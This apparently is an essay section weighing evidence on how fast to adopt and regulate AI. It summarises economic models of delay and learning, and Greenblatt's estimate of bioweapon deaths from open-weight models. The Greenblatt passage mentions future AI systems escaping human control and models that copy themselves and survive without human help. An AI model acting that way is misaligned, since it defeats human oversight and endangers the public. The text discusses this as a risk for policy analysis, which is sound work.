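Acemoglu and Lensman find that if the possible damage is large, faster improvement is a reason to adopt a technology more slowly. A more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Its benefits also come later, so a short delay loses relatively little of them.

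In the paper's example, people initially put the chance that a disaster is coming at 20 percent. If one is coming, it would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the industries using the technology could not switch back. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent. By the paper's formula, 20 years without a disaster would lower the estimate only to about 8 percent, which helps explain why adoption is so slow.

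Acemoglu and Lensman warn that the real values are hugely uncertain, so nobody should read this as a recommended timetable. They examine taxes on using the technology and temporary bans on its use in the riskiest industries, neither of which regulates development. That is closer to Casado's approach than their case for caution suggests. But a government can't keep an open-weight model from the riskiest users while everyone else tries it.

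The assumption that time alone reveals the danger also matters a great deal. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harm only by using the technology, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. In his two-period model, the technology brings a benefit b in each period. With probability μ it is harmful and does damage d, which is larger than b. People value the second period slightly less than the first, by a factor δ.

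If they can stop using the technology, adopting it fully in the first period is worth

b − μ × d + δ × (1 − μ) × b

The last term is the value of continuing if the technology turns out to be safe. Suppose b is 1, d is 4, μ is 35 percent and δ is 0.9. The expected loss in the first period is 0.4, but the option to continue is worth 0.585, so adoption is worthwhile.

The answer changes when people can't stop, or when laboratory tests can reveal the harm. Gans compares each case with one in which nobody can learn anything:

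| How people discover harm | If they can stop using the technology | If they can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| By using it | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, and some pessimists adopt faster |
| By testing it in a laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, and pessimists don't change |

An optimist here is someone who expects the benefits to exceed the damage. Some pessimists adopt faster because a little use may show them that the technology is safe.

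Casado could fairly cite Gans against a general pause, because many harms appear only in use, and a developer can withdraw a closed model if they prove serious. Gans's result gives much less support to publishing a model's weights to learn about its harms, because a closed release reveals many of the same harms and can be reversed. Gans was also thinking mainly of harms that society can survive and learn from, such as lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity.

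*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) turns this idea into a procedure. It recommends that the regulator either allow a release or first require a trial with a limited number of users. After a trial, the regulator would use the results to decide whether to permit a wider release or withdraw the product. The paper cites Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos as a real example of such a trial.

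Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning through both use and the passage of time. They favour a cap on how much a technology can expand in each period, with the regulator adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. In their model, this gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know how the company learns or how far its interests differ from society's. They consider a 2023 open letter urging a pause on giant AI experiments premature in hindsight, and they are not calling for an immediate slowdown. A cap suits a closed model, which a company can offer to more customers each month, better than a model with published weights, which becomes available to everybody at once.

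Whether to wait depends largely on whether people learn faster than the danger grows. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) makes this point about climate policy. Waiting can be best if learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better if learning is slow and tipping points may come quickly. For AI, the answer differs between hacking and biology. Officials tested Kimi K3's hacking ability in about a week, while the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took longer from start to publication than the whole runway for hacking. If the runway in biology is similar, the case for acting before proof is stronger there, even though the present evidence of danger is weaker.

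A delay can also give researchers time to make models safer, in which case its value depends on how productive their work is. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines a scenario based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, developing AI at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A plan that puts safety research first cuts this to 8 percent and costs customers 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services.

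In this scenario, keeping the danger below a fixed monthly limit takes at least 17 months of safety research, and development can last at most 30 months. If the research were half as productive as Gan assumes, it would take about 34 months and the plan would fail. Nobody has measured that productivity, so the figures illustrate the trade-off without showing that a delay would work.

### Greenblatt's estimate for open-weight models

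Soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried to quantify the harm from open-weight models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), he estimates that publishing such models would kill about 100,000 more people a year on average than if only well-protected closed models had this ability.

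Almost all of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic. Greenblatt estimates that Covid killed around 30 million people, and thinks the models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so his total requires an increase of about 0.33 points or some allowance for deadlier pandemics. He says the estimate is very uncertain and depends heavily on the number of bioterrorists who are even slightly competent.

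Greenblatt values each life at $1 million to $10 million and estimates the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. The $500 billion in the first example above is about the middle of that range, and $2,000 billion is four years of damage at $500 billion a year. He doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of publishing the weights are as large.

Yet he would not campaign against publishing these models, because he worries more about later AI systems escaping human control, a risk he puts at roughly 30 percent. Open weights let researchers outside the big companies study and alter capable models, and make the public more aware of what AI can do. He thinks these benefits probably outweigh the deaths, though he describes publication as "paying a large tax in blood". The benefits are uncertain enough that he wouldn't campaign for publication either.

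His argument shows how much can depend on C. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 35 percent chance that OpenAI's closed model o3 could give substantial help with such weapons if someone used it as effectively as possible. With p at 0.35 and the other values from the first example, a ban on publishing a similar model would prevent $35 billion of expected harm. The ban would be worthwhile unless its immediate cost, including lost safety research, exceeded about $31 billion. The later trial by Hong and colleagues is a reason to use a lower p for models of that generation.

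The research benefit is the most doubtful part of the argument. One reader replied that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could publish small models and keep the most dangerous ones closed without much harm to research. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was quite uncertain. He also says it would shrink if AI companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models.

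He would change his mind about more capable models. He thinks open weights will probably do more harm than good once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. He is less certain about models that greatly speed up research into new biological weapons. For the earlier models, he recommends removing virology from the training data, which might cut the risk to a half or a third. He also recommends much better screening of DNA orders, which he thinks could remove most of the risk. In the model's terms, better screening lowers u.

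### Tiny chances of enormous harm

A calculation like this can justify restricting almost anything if someone sets H high enough. If p is one in a million and the other values stay as in the first example, the government should act once H exceeds about $35,000 trillion, roughly 300 times what the world produces in a year. Anyone who includes harm to everyone who might ever be born can easily reach that figure. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs any earthly sacrifice.

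The same reasoning can justify hurrying. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers how delay would harm people alive now who will die without superintelligence. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and concludes that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the best choice in his model is to launch as soon as possible when the initial risk is low, unless safety research is progressing exceptionally fast, in which case a delay of a couple of months may be worthwhile. The numbers on both sides are vast and speculative, so the result depends almost entirely on which ones a person includes.

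This objection is good against arguments that rest on a one-in-a-million chance, but weaker when the chance is one in fifty. Homeowners insure against fires, though the chance of one in any given year is much lower than one in fifty. Narayanan and Kapoor would also resist drastic policies based on a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, but mainly because no reliable method supports the figure.

A government could answer them by setting a minimum standard for the evidence behind p. It might count a danger only if somebody had explained how the harm would happen and had run a test that the model could have failed. A successful attack on a realistic simulated network would qualify, but a survey of experts' fears would not. This standard is close to the minimum level of confidence that Brooks asks for, and much less than Casado demands. It would also exclude some real dangers that nobody yet knows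 how to test for, so a government that adopted it would have to pay to develop better tests.
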